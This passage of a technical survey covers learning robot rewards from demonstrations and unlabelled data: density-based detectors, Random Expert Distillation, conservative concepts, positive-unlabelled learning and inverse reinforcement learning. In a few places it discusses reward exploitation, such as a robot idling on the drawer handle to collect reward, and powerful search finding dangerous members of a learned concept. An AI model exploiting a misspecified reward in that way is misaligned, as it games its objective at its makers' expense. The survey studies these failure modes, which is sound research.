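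Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose successful pulls at 1 cm per second have twice the density of pulls at 4 cm per second. If the robot records the logarithm of speed instead, each density is multiplied by the speed, and the faster pull now has twice the density of the slower one. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, credit Le Lan and Dinh with showing in 2021 that likelihood tests can fail for this reason even when the model is perfect.

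*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists many repairs, including correcting for how simple an image is, checking whether its likelihood is typical instead of just high, and dividing by the likelihood under a second model. The second model stands in for the missing p(s) in Bayes' rule, so building it requires some information about what is common in general.

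Another fix is to measure density on the features of a pretrained image encoder. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, confirmed that a diffusion model, a newer kind of generative model, still assigns house numbers a higher density than the images it was trained on when it works on pixels. They then estimated the density of encoder features and tested the method on four collections of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 63.8% with the MAE encoder and 93.2% with DINOv2. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples in the DINOv2 features gave 93.1%, so nearly all the benefit came from the encoder.

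Kim and Yoon's own repair supports the same conclusion. It uses a pretrained encoder to compare each image with the training set, and adds more noise to images that are less similar. Noise lowers the likelihood the flow assigns to an image, and across ten pairs of datasets the familiar images then received higher likelihoods than the unfamiliar ones. But the method worked about as well when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, so the encoder's comparison was already enough to separate the two groups.

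Likelihood works much better on short lists of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon compared a flow with 13 other detectors on 47 datasets of ordinary tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 85.8%, against 76.9% for Deep SVDD and 65.6% for the one-class SVM. They tuned every method for its average score on these datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. A reward based on joint angles and forces is closer to this case than one based on camera images. On image features, the flow's score ranged from 95% for CIFAR-10 to 58% for house numbers. The low score is probably because the encoder kept little of what distinguishes one digit from another. A reward would have the same problem if its encoder kept too little information to tell one drawer from another.

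### From boundary to reward

A detector only has to sort inputs, but a reward also has to guide a policy that starts out far from success. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, build such a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Each example is a pair (s, a) of a state and the action that the expert took in it. The method, RED for short, works as follows:

1. Create a network f with random weights and never train it. It turns each pair into a list of arbitrary numbers.
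2. Train a second network g to predict those numbers for the expert's pairs.
3. For any new pair, measure the prediction error L(s, a) = ‖g(s, a) − f(s, a)‖². It is small near the expert's pairs and usually larger elsewhere, because nothing in training corrected g there.
4. Set the reward to r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)), with σ chosen so that most of the expert's pairs get nearly 1.
5. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward stays fixed throughout.

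The exponential gives partial credit for near misses. With an all-or-nothing reward, an agent choosing among continuous actions would almost never find a rewarded one by chance. RED could also collapse in its own way if g matched f everywhere, because every pair would then earn a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues found that standard training doesn't cause this, but they haven't proved that it can't.

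The experiments compared RED with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which keeps retraining a discriminator while the policy learns. Five of the six tasks involved simulated bodies, with four demonstrations each. In the sixth, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles after a single demonstration by a human driver. The table gives the true score, which the learner was not given, with its standard deviation.

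| Task | RED | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 ± 4 | 3,614 ± 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,072 ± 85 | 4,516 ± 549 |
| Reacher | −10.4 ± 5.2 | −32.4 ± 39.8 |
| Walker2d | 4,481 ± 21 | 4,878 ± 2,848 |
| Ant | 3,553 ± 349 | 3,187 ± 904 |
| Driving | 4,825 ± 1,552 | 795 ± 395 |

The driving score is the distance covered without a collision, and 7,485 is the whole track. Copying the driver's actions directly scored 1,033. RED gave almost no reward to collisions and near-collisions, even without any labelled examples of either. Wang and colleagues did help it by adding a penalty for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state, which makes sense for a car because such an episode has probably ended in a crash.

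On HalfCheetah and Ant, RED worked well only when the policy began as a copy of the demonstrations, whereas GAIL could start from random behaviour. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that RED can struggle when the first policy is far from the expert. The formula suggests that this happens because, if L is large everywhere the agent goes, the reward stays close to zero and hardly indicates which way to move. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that RED also performs worse when demonstrations are sparse. Wang and colleagues point out an opposite problem, that an expert who acts randomly enough may eventually try every action in every state, making the reward flat.

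RED also has no term for finishing the task. If the demonstrator paused with the gripper on the drawer handle, the state-action pair "gripper on handle, no movement" appears in the demonstrations, so a robot that stays there forever can collect nearly full reward at every step.

### Typical outcomes and good outcomes

All these methods measure how much an outcome resembles the examples, but the makers want to know how good it is. Suppose an unusually smooth way of opening the middle drawer has density 1, because no demonstrator used it, and opening the upper drawer has density 3, because it looks nearly the same in a photograph as opening the middle one. Any density threshold low enough to accept the smooth pull also accepts the wrong drawer. More photographs would only make the estimates of the two densities more precise.

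Ruff and colleagues' experiment with stop signs shows both errors. They trained Deep SVDD on 780 pictures of real stop signs and tested it on 270 more, plus 20 pictures of signs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Its AUROC was 80.3%, which means that in about one in five pairs of a real and an altered sign, the real one got the higher anomaly score. The pictures ranked most anomalous included both altered signs and real ones that were photographed from an odd angle and badly cropped.

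A policy trained on such a score gets no extra reward for improving on the demonstrators, and may lose reward if it does. How much this matters depends on the task. If the demonstrations are already good and mistakes have serious consequences, a robot's makers may want it to stick to familiar behaviour.

### Conservative concepts

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue for deliberately accepting this drawback. They imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also cover tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make but useless. The narrowest rule covers only the 10,000 originals, none of which the system can copy exactly. They want a "conservative" concept in between, which would lead the system to make a fairly average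 screwdriver.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a class and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also covers −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and adds only five members, and "primes from 3 to 19" adds three. The entry then uses a burrito that must be safe to eat to show why a narrow boundary helps. A learner that looks for the simplest rule needs a labelled example of each poison, because seeing one burrito with botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin. A learner that stays close to the good burritos avoids both, since none of the good ones contained either.

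The argument is strongest when a false positive does far more harm than a missed success. If accepting a bad outcome does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the system should accept only outcomes that are more than about 99% likely to be good. But a one-class score can't be read as that probability, because it leaves out p(s).

The proposal also doesn't settle how to weigh simplicity against narrowness. A conservative learner might well require both the lamp and the open drawer, because that rule is only slightly longer and covers fewer scenes. Taylor and colleagues suggest counting only the unambiguous cases as positive, which resembles taking the closure and can likewise shrink to the examples alone. They say it isn't clear whether "conservative" describes one natural kind of concept.

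Optimisation is a further difficulty. Taylor and colleagues warn that if an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) selects the important features, strange objects may match the examples on those features. The Arbital entry concedes that even a narrow concept may contain some dangerous members, which a powerful search could find. It suggests that the system flag unusual steps in its plans for a person to check.

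Paul Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, doubts in a comment on the entry that the idea is needed. Christiano considers it hopeless for a system to work out from examples alone what people mean by "burrito". If a slow but reliable judge can decide whether a given object is a burrito, however, a learner able to grasp "definitely a burrito" could earn high reward by making only those, with no special method for conservatism. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether such a judge would catch poisons that its builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge might need to check only about 1% of cases, and could therefore spend 50 times as much computation on each as the system that made the burrito. Such a judge would also supply the labelled failures that one-class methods do without.

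## What do unlabelled examples add?

Suppose the laboratory's archive holds 10,000 recordings of the cabinet, and the middle drawer opens in 3,000 of them. Somebody has watched part of the archive and labelled 600 successes. Of the 9,400 unlabelled recordings, 2,400 are also successes, so η is about 26%, although the laboratory doesn't know this.

An obvious approach is to train a classifier to tell the labelled recordings from the unlabelled ones. This can work even though about a quarter of the recordings it learns to reject are successes. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) proved that the classifier's output differs from the true probability of success only by a constant factor, as long as the labelled successes are a random sample of all the successes.

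### Labels as a random sample

Write y = 1 if the drawer opens in recording x, and z = 1 if the recording has a label. Elkan and Noto assume that every success has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever it looks like. They call this "selected completely at random". Since failures never get a label,

p(z = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) · c, and so p(y = 1 | x) = p(z = 1 | x) / c.

In the archive, c is 600/3,000 = 0.2. An ideal classifier therefore outputs 0.2 for a recording that is certainly a success, and 0.1 for one with a 50% chance. Anyone who mistook these outputs for success probabilities would conclude that the archive contains no clear successes. The outputs still rank the recordings correctly, and dividing them by c converts them to success probabilities.

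Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over labelled successes held back from training. This works if each one is unmistakably a success, because the output should then be exactly c. In a test on artificial data, 20 held-back examples gave an estimate of 0.193, and the true value was 0.2.

Elkan and Noto also use c to weight the unlabelled examples. Each one enters the training data twice, as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w, where w is the chance that an unlabelled example of this kind is positive. For the recording with a 50% chance of success, w is 44%, since the missing label is slight evidence of failure. They tested this on a specialised database of 2,453 proteins and 4,906 unlabelled records from a general database, 348 of which belonged in the specialised one. The weighted classifier reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for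 a classifier trained with all the true labels.

If the photographs of successes come from outside the archive, there is no c to estimate, but the archive still helps. Let p₊ be the density of successes, p₋ that of failures and pᵤ that of the archive. The archive is a mixture, pᵤ = ηp₊ + (1 − η)p₋, and dividing by p₊ gives

pᵤ / p₊ = η + (1 − η) · p₋ / p₊.

A learner can estimate the left side from the data, and it increases with p₋/p₊, the ratio that best separates failures from successes. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) conclude in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that a learner can find the best classifier for any chosen limit on the share of successes it rejects, without knowing η. It does this by accepting as few unlabelled examples as possible while staying within that limit on the known successes.

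This solves the earlier problem, where the smooth pull had density 1 among the successes and the wrong drawer had density 3. Suppose their densities in the archive are 0.4 and 12. The ratio pᵤ/p₊ is then 0.4 for the smooth pull and 4 for the wrong drawer. The smooth pull has the lower ratio, so it now ranks as more likely to be a success.

### The loss on failures that nobody labelled

Ranking does not reveal how many failures a classifier accepts. For that, the mixture formula has to be applied to losses. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a classifier's answer is. Write L₊⁻ for the average loss on successes if the right answer were "failure", Lᵤ⁻ for the same average over the archive, and L₋⁻ for the average over the true failures. Because the archive is a mixture,

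Lᵤ⁻ = ηL₊⁻ + (1 − η)L₋⁻, and so (1 − η)L₋⁻ = Lᵤ⁻ − ηL₊⁻.

Both terms on the right are averages over data that the laboratory has. Adding the ordinary loss on successes, L₊⁺, gives the total expected loss, which statisticians call the risk:

R = ηL₊⁺ + Lᵤ⁻ − ηL₊⁻.

Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama introduced estimators of this kind in 2014 and 2015. These estimators are unbiased, meaning that for any fixed classifier the estimate is right on average if η is correct.

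Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of held-out successes and 40% of the archive. Its false positive rate, the share of failures it accepts, is (0.40 − 0.9η)/(1 − η).

| η | False positive rate | Share of accepted recordings that are successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 19% | 67.5% |
| 45% | −1% (impossible) | 101% (impossible) |

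Every row uses the same classifier and data. When η is 30%, two-thirds of the recordings the classifier accepts are successes, so it might work as a rough reward. When η is 10%, more than three-quarters of the recordings it accepts are failures.

If η is known, an archive can replace a good many labelled failures. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a comparison of error bounds for models of limited flexibility. With n₊ positives, the bound for nᵤ unlabelled examples is better than the bound for n₋ labelled failures when

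η/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − η)/√n₋.

For η = 0.5, 100 positives and 59,900 unlabelled examples, the left side is 0.054, so the archive is as useful as about 85 labelled failures. Even an infinite archive would be only as useful as 100, because the formula subtracts a loss that the learner estimates from 100 positives. If η is 0.1 and the numbers of examples stay the same, the archive is as useful as about 4,100 labelled failures, because most of it is then failures.

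### Why the estimate falls below zero

The unbiased estimate is reliable for a classifier chosen in advance, but training searches for the classifier with the lowest estimate. A flexible neural network can memorise 100 photographs, accept exactly those and reject the whole archive. With η = 0.5 its estimated risk is

0.5 × 0 + 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

A perfect classifier would score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Minimising the formula therefore selects the network that has memorised the photographs. Used as a reward, this network is the degenerate one that accepts only the examples. If the loss has no upper limit, training can keep lowering the estimate indefinitely by making the network more confident about the same 100 photographs.

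The true loss on failures cannot be negative, so Kiryo and colleagues put a floor under its estimate:

R = ηL₊⁺ + max{0, Lᵤ⁻ − ηL₊⁻}.

Each training step uses a small batch of data. While the difference Lᵤ⁻ − ηL₊⁻ is positive, the step reduces the risk as usual. When the difference falls below zero, the step raises it again, which partly undoes the memorising. Flooring the difference at zero makes the risk estimate slightly too high on average, but for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

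Kiryo and colleagues tested the method, nnPU, by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Under the unbiased estimate, the network's risk on the training data kept falling below zero while its risk on new digits rose. With the floor, the risk on new digits did not climb back up and ended lower than that of a network trained on the 100 even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, replace the maximum with the absolute value of the difference. This makes the special training step unnecessary, and they report similar or slightly better accuracy.

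A floor at zero keeps the estimated loss on failures from going negative, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. An estimate of zero may mean that the classifier rejects every failure, that it has begun to memorise the positives, or that η is too high.

### Why the data cannot reveal η

The impossible row of the table still puts an upper limit on η. A false positive rate can't be negative, so 0.40 − 0.9η must be at least zero, and η can be at most 44%. Every classifier gives such a limit, equal to the share of the archive it accepts divided by the share of successes it accepts. A stricter classifier that accepts 50% of the successes and 16% of the archive would lower the limit to 32%.

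No classifier gives a lower limit in the same way. Suppose 30% of the archive looks exactly like the photographs of the open middle drawer. If all of those recordings are successes, η is 30%. But two thirds of them may show a drawer that stopped at 50 mm, short of the required 54 mm, a difference the front camera can't detect. In that case η is 10%. The photographs and the archive are identical in both cases, so collecting more of either doesn't help tell the cases apart.

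Blanchard and colleagues therefore require that no part of the failures has the same distribution as the successes, a condition that later work calls irreducibility. Formally, p₋ cannot equal γp₊ + (1 − γ)q for any γ above zero and any distribution q. Failures then almost never resemble some kinds of success. For these, p₋/p₊ is close to zero, so pᵤ/p₊ is close to η. The prior η is therefore the lowest limit that any classifier can give.

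A program can therefore estimate η by searching for the classifier with the lowest ratio. Chance can mislead this search, because among thousands of classifiers that each accept only one or two of the photographs, some will happen to accept too little of the archive. Blanchard and colleagues' estimator allows for this by adding a margin for sampling error. It also gives a one-sided confidence interval, which can put an upper bound on η but not a lower one. Elkan and Noto's average is steadier than a search for the lowest ratio, but it needs the stronger assumption that practically all the labelled successes are unmistakable.

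If some failures look like every kind of success, both methods overestimate η. Suppose the true value is 30%, but p₋/p₊ never falls below 0.1. The lowest ratio of unlabelled to positive density is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%. Using 37% for η gives the classifier in the table an estimated false positive rate of 11%, but its true rate is 19%. Near-misses that the camera can't distinguish from successes therefore make the reward model look better than it is.

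For training, a slightly high value of η can be harmless or even useful. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method on four datasets with η set between 0.8 and 1.2 times its true value. Setting η too low did more damage than setting it too high, and on two of the datasets 1.1 times the true value gave the best result. They suggest that a higher η makes the floor take effect sooner and so reduces memorising. A laboratory might therefore train with one value of η and report the false positive rate for a range of others.

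### When the labelled successes are the easy ones

People who label successes tend to pick clear ones. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) argues that most real data violate this assumption, because people label the positives that are easier to obtain or more obvious.

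Suppose the classifier in the table accepts 90% of the labelled successes but only 60% of all successes, because the labelled ones are easy. If the laboratory knows from another source that η is 30%, it will calculate a false positive rate of 19% using the 90% figure, but the real rate is (0.40 − 0.6 × 0.3)/0.7, or 31%. If it instead estimates η from the same photographs, and nobody ever labels the harder half of the successes, it will count only the easier half and get 15%. Training then treats the harder successes as failures, and the reward becomes too strict.

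One fix replaces the constant c with a labelling probability e(x) that depends on the recording. A labelled success with e(x) = 0.05 then stands for 20 successes, itself and 19 similar unlabelled ones, and the risk formula weights it accordingly. However, e(x) is hard to find because the data determine only the product e(x) · p(y = 1 | x). A product of 0.02 could come from a recording that is certain to be a success and has a 2% labelling probability, or from one with a 10% chance of success and a 20% labelling probability. *Learning from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data via Threshold Calibration* (Teisseyre et al., 2025) avoids estimating e(x) by adjusting the classifier's threshold, but this also requires an assumption about how people choose what to label.

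*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) analyses a method that first drops any labelled positive with no unlabelled example near it. Among the classifiers that accept the remaining labelled positives, it then looks for the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled examples. The method's guarantee allows biased labelling as long as no sizeable group of successes is too rare among the labelled ones. The guarantee also requires a gap between successes and failures, which the drawers at 50 mm and 54 mm would hardly provide.

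Hammoudeh and Lowd deal with a more extreme case, in which the labelled positives may have nothing in common with the positives that the classifier will meet. They need two archives, an old one with the same kinds of success as the labelled examples and a new one from the conditions of use. They also assume that failures look the same in both. The method has two steps:

1. Run PU learning on the labelled positives and the old archive, and weight each old recording by its estimated probability of being a failure. The weighted archive acts as a set of labelled failures.
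2. Train the final classifier on these failures and the new archive, with the roles of successes and failures exchanged. The labelled positives can be added in case some of them are still relevant.

The table shows the error rate on new data for nnPU, for the version of the two-step method that keeps the labelled positives, and for a classifier trained on true labels from the new conditions.

| Task | nnPU | Two-step method | True labels |
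|---|---|---|---|
| Odd digits, all kinds labelled | 5.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| Odd digits, only 7s and 9s labelled | 35.1% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Photographs of vehicles, only planes labelled | 27.4% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| Spam from 2007, only spam from 2005 labelled | 40.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the labelled digits are representative, and using the two-step method nearly doubles the error. The spam test violates the method's assumption, since most of the legitimate mail came from Enron in the old archive and from a university server in the new one. The two-step method still beats nnPU on that test, but it makes more than 40 times as many errors as the classifier with true labels.

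### An archive from somewhere else

The archive may also come from the wrong population. Suppose fast pulls make up 10% of the labelled successes but half the archive, because the recordings come from a laboratory that studied fast pulls. A learner that treats the archive as failures, with the same total weight as the successes, does better by rejecting fast pulls, since this misclassifies 10% of the successes but matches the assumed failure label on half the archive. This can't happen with a matching archive and suitable weights, because each kind of success then appears in the archive at exactly η times its frequency among the successes.

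Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, whose reference distribution corresponds to such an archive, prove that this ordinary kind of training can fail no matter how much data there is. Under their replacement, the learner must accept nearly all the labelled successes and, while meeting that requirement, as little of the archive as possible, so it can no longer reject the fast pulls.

One round of this isn't enough. If the archive also contains many recordings of a different cabinet, the learner may reject as many of those as it can, even if that means accepting some openings of the upper drawer. The algorithm therefore runs about 1/ε rounds, where ε is the permitted error. Each round keeps only the part of the archive where the previous round's answer might still be wrong. The final classifier accepts the recordings that every round accepted.

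The number of examples needed depends on how badly the archive matches real use. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis require that any group with share m of the archive has a share of at most m^(1/q)/σ in real use. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the learner then needs (d + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) examples, where d is the VC dimension, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. If half the archive matches real use and the other half is irrelevant, then σ = 1/2 and q = 1, and an error of 10% takes about 400 examples for each unit of d. With q = 2 and the same σ, it takes about 160,000.

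Computing time is a separate obstacle. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) points out that even for half-spaces and a bell-shaped reference distribution, the time grows as a power of the number of measurements, with an exponent that rises as ε falls.

If a kind of failure never occurs in the archive, the condition fails for every σ and q, because a zero share in the archive permits only a zero share in use. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Augmented Classes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cat detector whose unlabelled pictures contain no tigers. When a tiger appears, the detector can only call it a cat or something outside the cat family. They add a second unlabelled collection from the new conditions, tigers included, and extend the risk formula to three classes, which requires three class shares instead of one.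 A policy in training keeps finding new kinds of failure, so a robot's archive would need these additions repeatedly.

### Tuning without labelled failures

Every method here has settings, such as the learning rate and the moment to stop training, and researchers have often chosen them with a validation set that includes labelled negatives. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* asks how 17 algorithms perform when nobody has such a set. One substitute follows from the mixture formula:

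accuracy = 2η × (share of positives accepted) + (share of unlabelled examples rejected) − η.

For the classifier in the first table and η = 30%, this gives 0.54 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 84%. The last term is the same for every classifier, so we can leave it out when comparing them.

On one division of CIFAR-10 into positives and negatives, 16 of the 17 algorithms lost at most 2.6 percentage points of accuracy when their settings were chosen using this formula instead of the true labels. nnPU scored 82.0% instead of 82.4%. The exception, Holistic-PU, fell from 81.8% to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. A second substitute treats the unlabelled examples as negatives and computes AUROC, so it doesn't need η. It works well for choosing a good ranking but can leave the threshold in the wrong place. nnPU's accuracy fell to 75.6% with it.

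Many benchmarks remove the labelled positives from the archive, which lowers its share of successes, and then apply formulas that assume a complete archive. This mismatch lowered the scores of several algorithms and affected them more than tuning did. Putting the labelled positives back among the unlabelled examples raised the unbiased method's score from 80.2% to 85.9% and nnPU's from 82.0% to 85.5%. No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

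So PU methods can usually be tuned without labelled failures, but the accuracy formula still needs η. If η is 30%, the formula gives 84% for the classifier that accepts 90% of successes and 40% of the archive, and 82% for one that accepts 80% and 36%. If η is 10%, it gives 68% and 70%, so the laboratory would choose the second classifier instead.

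## What can be inferred from the options a demonstrator passed over?

A demonstration, unlike a photograph of an open drawer, shows what else the robot could have done, provided we know which options were open at each moment. Suppose a glass vase stands in front of the cabinet, and the shortest route to the middle drawer passes over it. Five people guide the arm to the drawer, and all five take the longer way round. If they are competent and prefer short routes, their detour is evidence that something is wrong with passing over the vase, even though nobody has labelled any route a failure.

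Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards that meet this condition for a given policy. These include the degenerate reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, even one that smashes the vase the demonstrator walked around.

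One remedy is to require the demonstrations to beat every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this works badly with imperfect demonstrators, because there may be no reward that makes their behaviour clearly better than every alternative.

### Paths not taken

Ziebart and colleagues assume instead that people take better paths more often, without always taking the best one. The probability of a path is

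P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(path′)).

Here R(path) is the total reward along the path, and the sum Z runs over every path the demonstrator could have taken. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The model is called "maximum entropy" because, among all the distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, it adds the fewest further preferences among paths.

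The learner picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Raising the reward of a path that nobody took increases the normalizing constant Z, which lowers the probability of the paths people did take. Every path not taken therefore counts as an implicit negative example. A reward of zero everywhere makes all paths equally likely, so it is the best explanation only if the demonstrators seem to have chosen at random.

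The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the path or whether it passes over the vase. To adjust a weight, the learner compares how often the feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often the current reward predicts it. Suppose two of the four routes to the drawer go over the vase, but only one of 20 demonstrations does. With a weight of zero, the model predicts 50%, so the learner lowers the weight until the prediction is 5%, which happens at ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94. If none of the 20 demonstrations went over the vase, the weight would keep falling forever unless the learner also penalised large weights.

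IRL weights each path by how attractive it would have been to the demonstrator. The size principle is the special case in which all permitted paths have the same reward and the others are impossible.

The result also depends on how the model counts options. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model in which the driver chooses separately at each junction gives the third route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each, so it is more surprising under that model when a driver avoids the third route.

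Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. In 53.0% of these trips, the route it rated most likely matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route by distance. The figure was 46.6% for a maximum-margin method and 43.1% for choosing the fastest route. To save computation, they compared the demonstrated routes only with a fixed set of reasonably good ones, so the implicit negatives were routes that a sensible driver might have considered. When there are too many paths to add up, later methods compare the demonstrations with samples of the current policy's behaviour, and this comparison is the basis of adversarial imitation.

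### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Maximum-entropy IRL rules out the zero reward in most cases, but many other rewards still fit equally well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, presents a result that economists and machine learning researchers both reached. Two rewards lead a maximum-entropy demonstrator to the same policy exactly when they differ by

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

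where Φ is any bounded function of the state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This difference is called a shaping term. If Φ is constant, it simply adds a constant to the reward.

For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 while the gripper holds the drawer handle and 0 otherwise. The shaping term subtracts 9 from the reward when the robot takes hold of the handle. It later adds 1 for each step that the robot keeps holding on and 10 when it lets go. Discounted back to the moment of the grasp, these additions always total exactly 9, which cancels the subtraction, so the robot behaves as before. A negative number in a learned reward therefore doesn't show that the demonstrator thought the action was bad.

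The gains and losses in reward cancel only if the cabinet behaves as it did during the demonstrations. If someone fits a slippery handle, the robot may lose 9 points on a grasp that fails and gain nothing back. A reward that led the robot to reproduce the demonstrations perfectly could then discourage it from reaching for the handle.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for every reward that fits a given policy.

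We can choose any value for each state, and the formula, which this 2025 paper takes from earlier work, then gives the one matching reward. If we choose zero for every state, the reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. That reward fits the demonstrator's behavior perfectly, but it only describes the behavior without explaining it.

Extra assumptions can narrow down the possible rewards. Kang shows that if the reward of one action is fixed in every state, the demonstrator's policy determines the rewards of all the other actions, as long as the learner also knows γ and how actions change the state. In a classic economic model of bus maintenance, the action with the fixed reward is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Assuming instead that the reward depends only on the state determines it up to a constant, but only under a condition on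 how actions change the state. The condition fails, for instance, if the state includes a lamp that the robot can't affect. The learner then can't tell from the demonstrations whether the lamp matters, and a reward for having it on wouldn't affect the robot's behavior until the robot could reach the switch.

More demonstrations don't remove this ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the avoidable error in predicting the expert's paths shrinks roughly as 1/n with n demonstrations. The error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but they measure it by how much each combination of weights affects behaviour, so a combination that has no effect can stay wrong however many demonstrations there are.

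### Inferring what is forbidden

People often state safety requirements as bans rather than penalties. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the learner knows the ordinary reward, such as a preference for short paths, and must infer which states or actions are forbidden.

A ban gives some paths a probability of zero and leaves the rewards of the others unchanged. If the banned paths made up a share p of what the model expected, Z shrinks to (1 − p)Z, and every remaining path becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. For N independent demonstrations that all respect the ban, the likelihood is multiplied by

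(1 − p)^(−N).

If 60% of the expected paths pass over the vase, five demonstrations that avoid it multiply the odds of a ban on passing over it by 0.4⁻⁵, or about 98. Someone who gave the ban a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 50%. If only 2% of the expected paths go behind the cabinet, where there is a loose cable, and the same five demonstrations also avoid the cable, they multiply the odds of a ban there by only 0.98⁻⁵, or about 1.1. It would take 227 such demonstrations to provide as much evidence about the cable as five provide about the vase.

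Demonstrations can reveal bans on tempting options, but they provide almost no evidence about hazards off the usual path. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated grid where the agent had to travel from the bottom left to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, their method found several of the real bans but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move an agent would hardly ever make even if it were allowed.

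The makers can learn about the cable faster by moving the arm's starting position so that the natural route passes close to the cable, which raises p. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) develops a method for choosing informative demonstrations, because learning from whatever demonstrations are available can take many of them.

The formula also has a degenerate solution, which is to ban everything the demonstrators didn't do, because a larger p always gives a higher likelihood. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple bans, such as one on a single state. They add the ban with the largest p, recalculate, and stop when another ban would barely improve the fit. The threshold for stopping is a matter of judgement. A low threshold produced more false bans, as did having few demonstrations.

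They also tried the method on people. After learning a reward from walks across an empty floor, they added an obstacle and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The method divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly marked the centre of the obstacle as forbidden, but it also marked three free squares. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the bans it had already found made people unlikely to go there.

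### From grids to robots

A robot arm moves through continuous space, so nobody can list all the possible bans. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a neural network to judge which states are forbidden. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, object that this kind of training pushes every state the policy visits towards "forbidden", even if the demonstrators went there too. They treat the policy's states as unlabelled instead:

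1. Train a policy to earn a high reward while respecting the bans found so far, and run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations.
2. Keep the rollouts that earn sufficiently more than the matching demonstration. Each of them has presumably broken a ban somewhere, but nobody knows where.
3. Within these rollouts, flag the states that are further than a set distance from every demonstrated state.
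4. Train a classifier with the demonstrated states as permitted and the flagged states as forbidden, then repeat.

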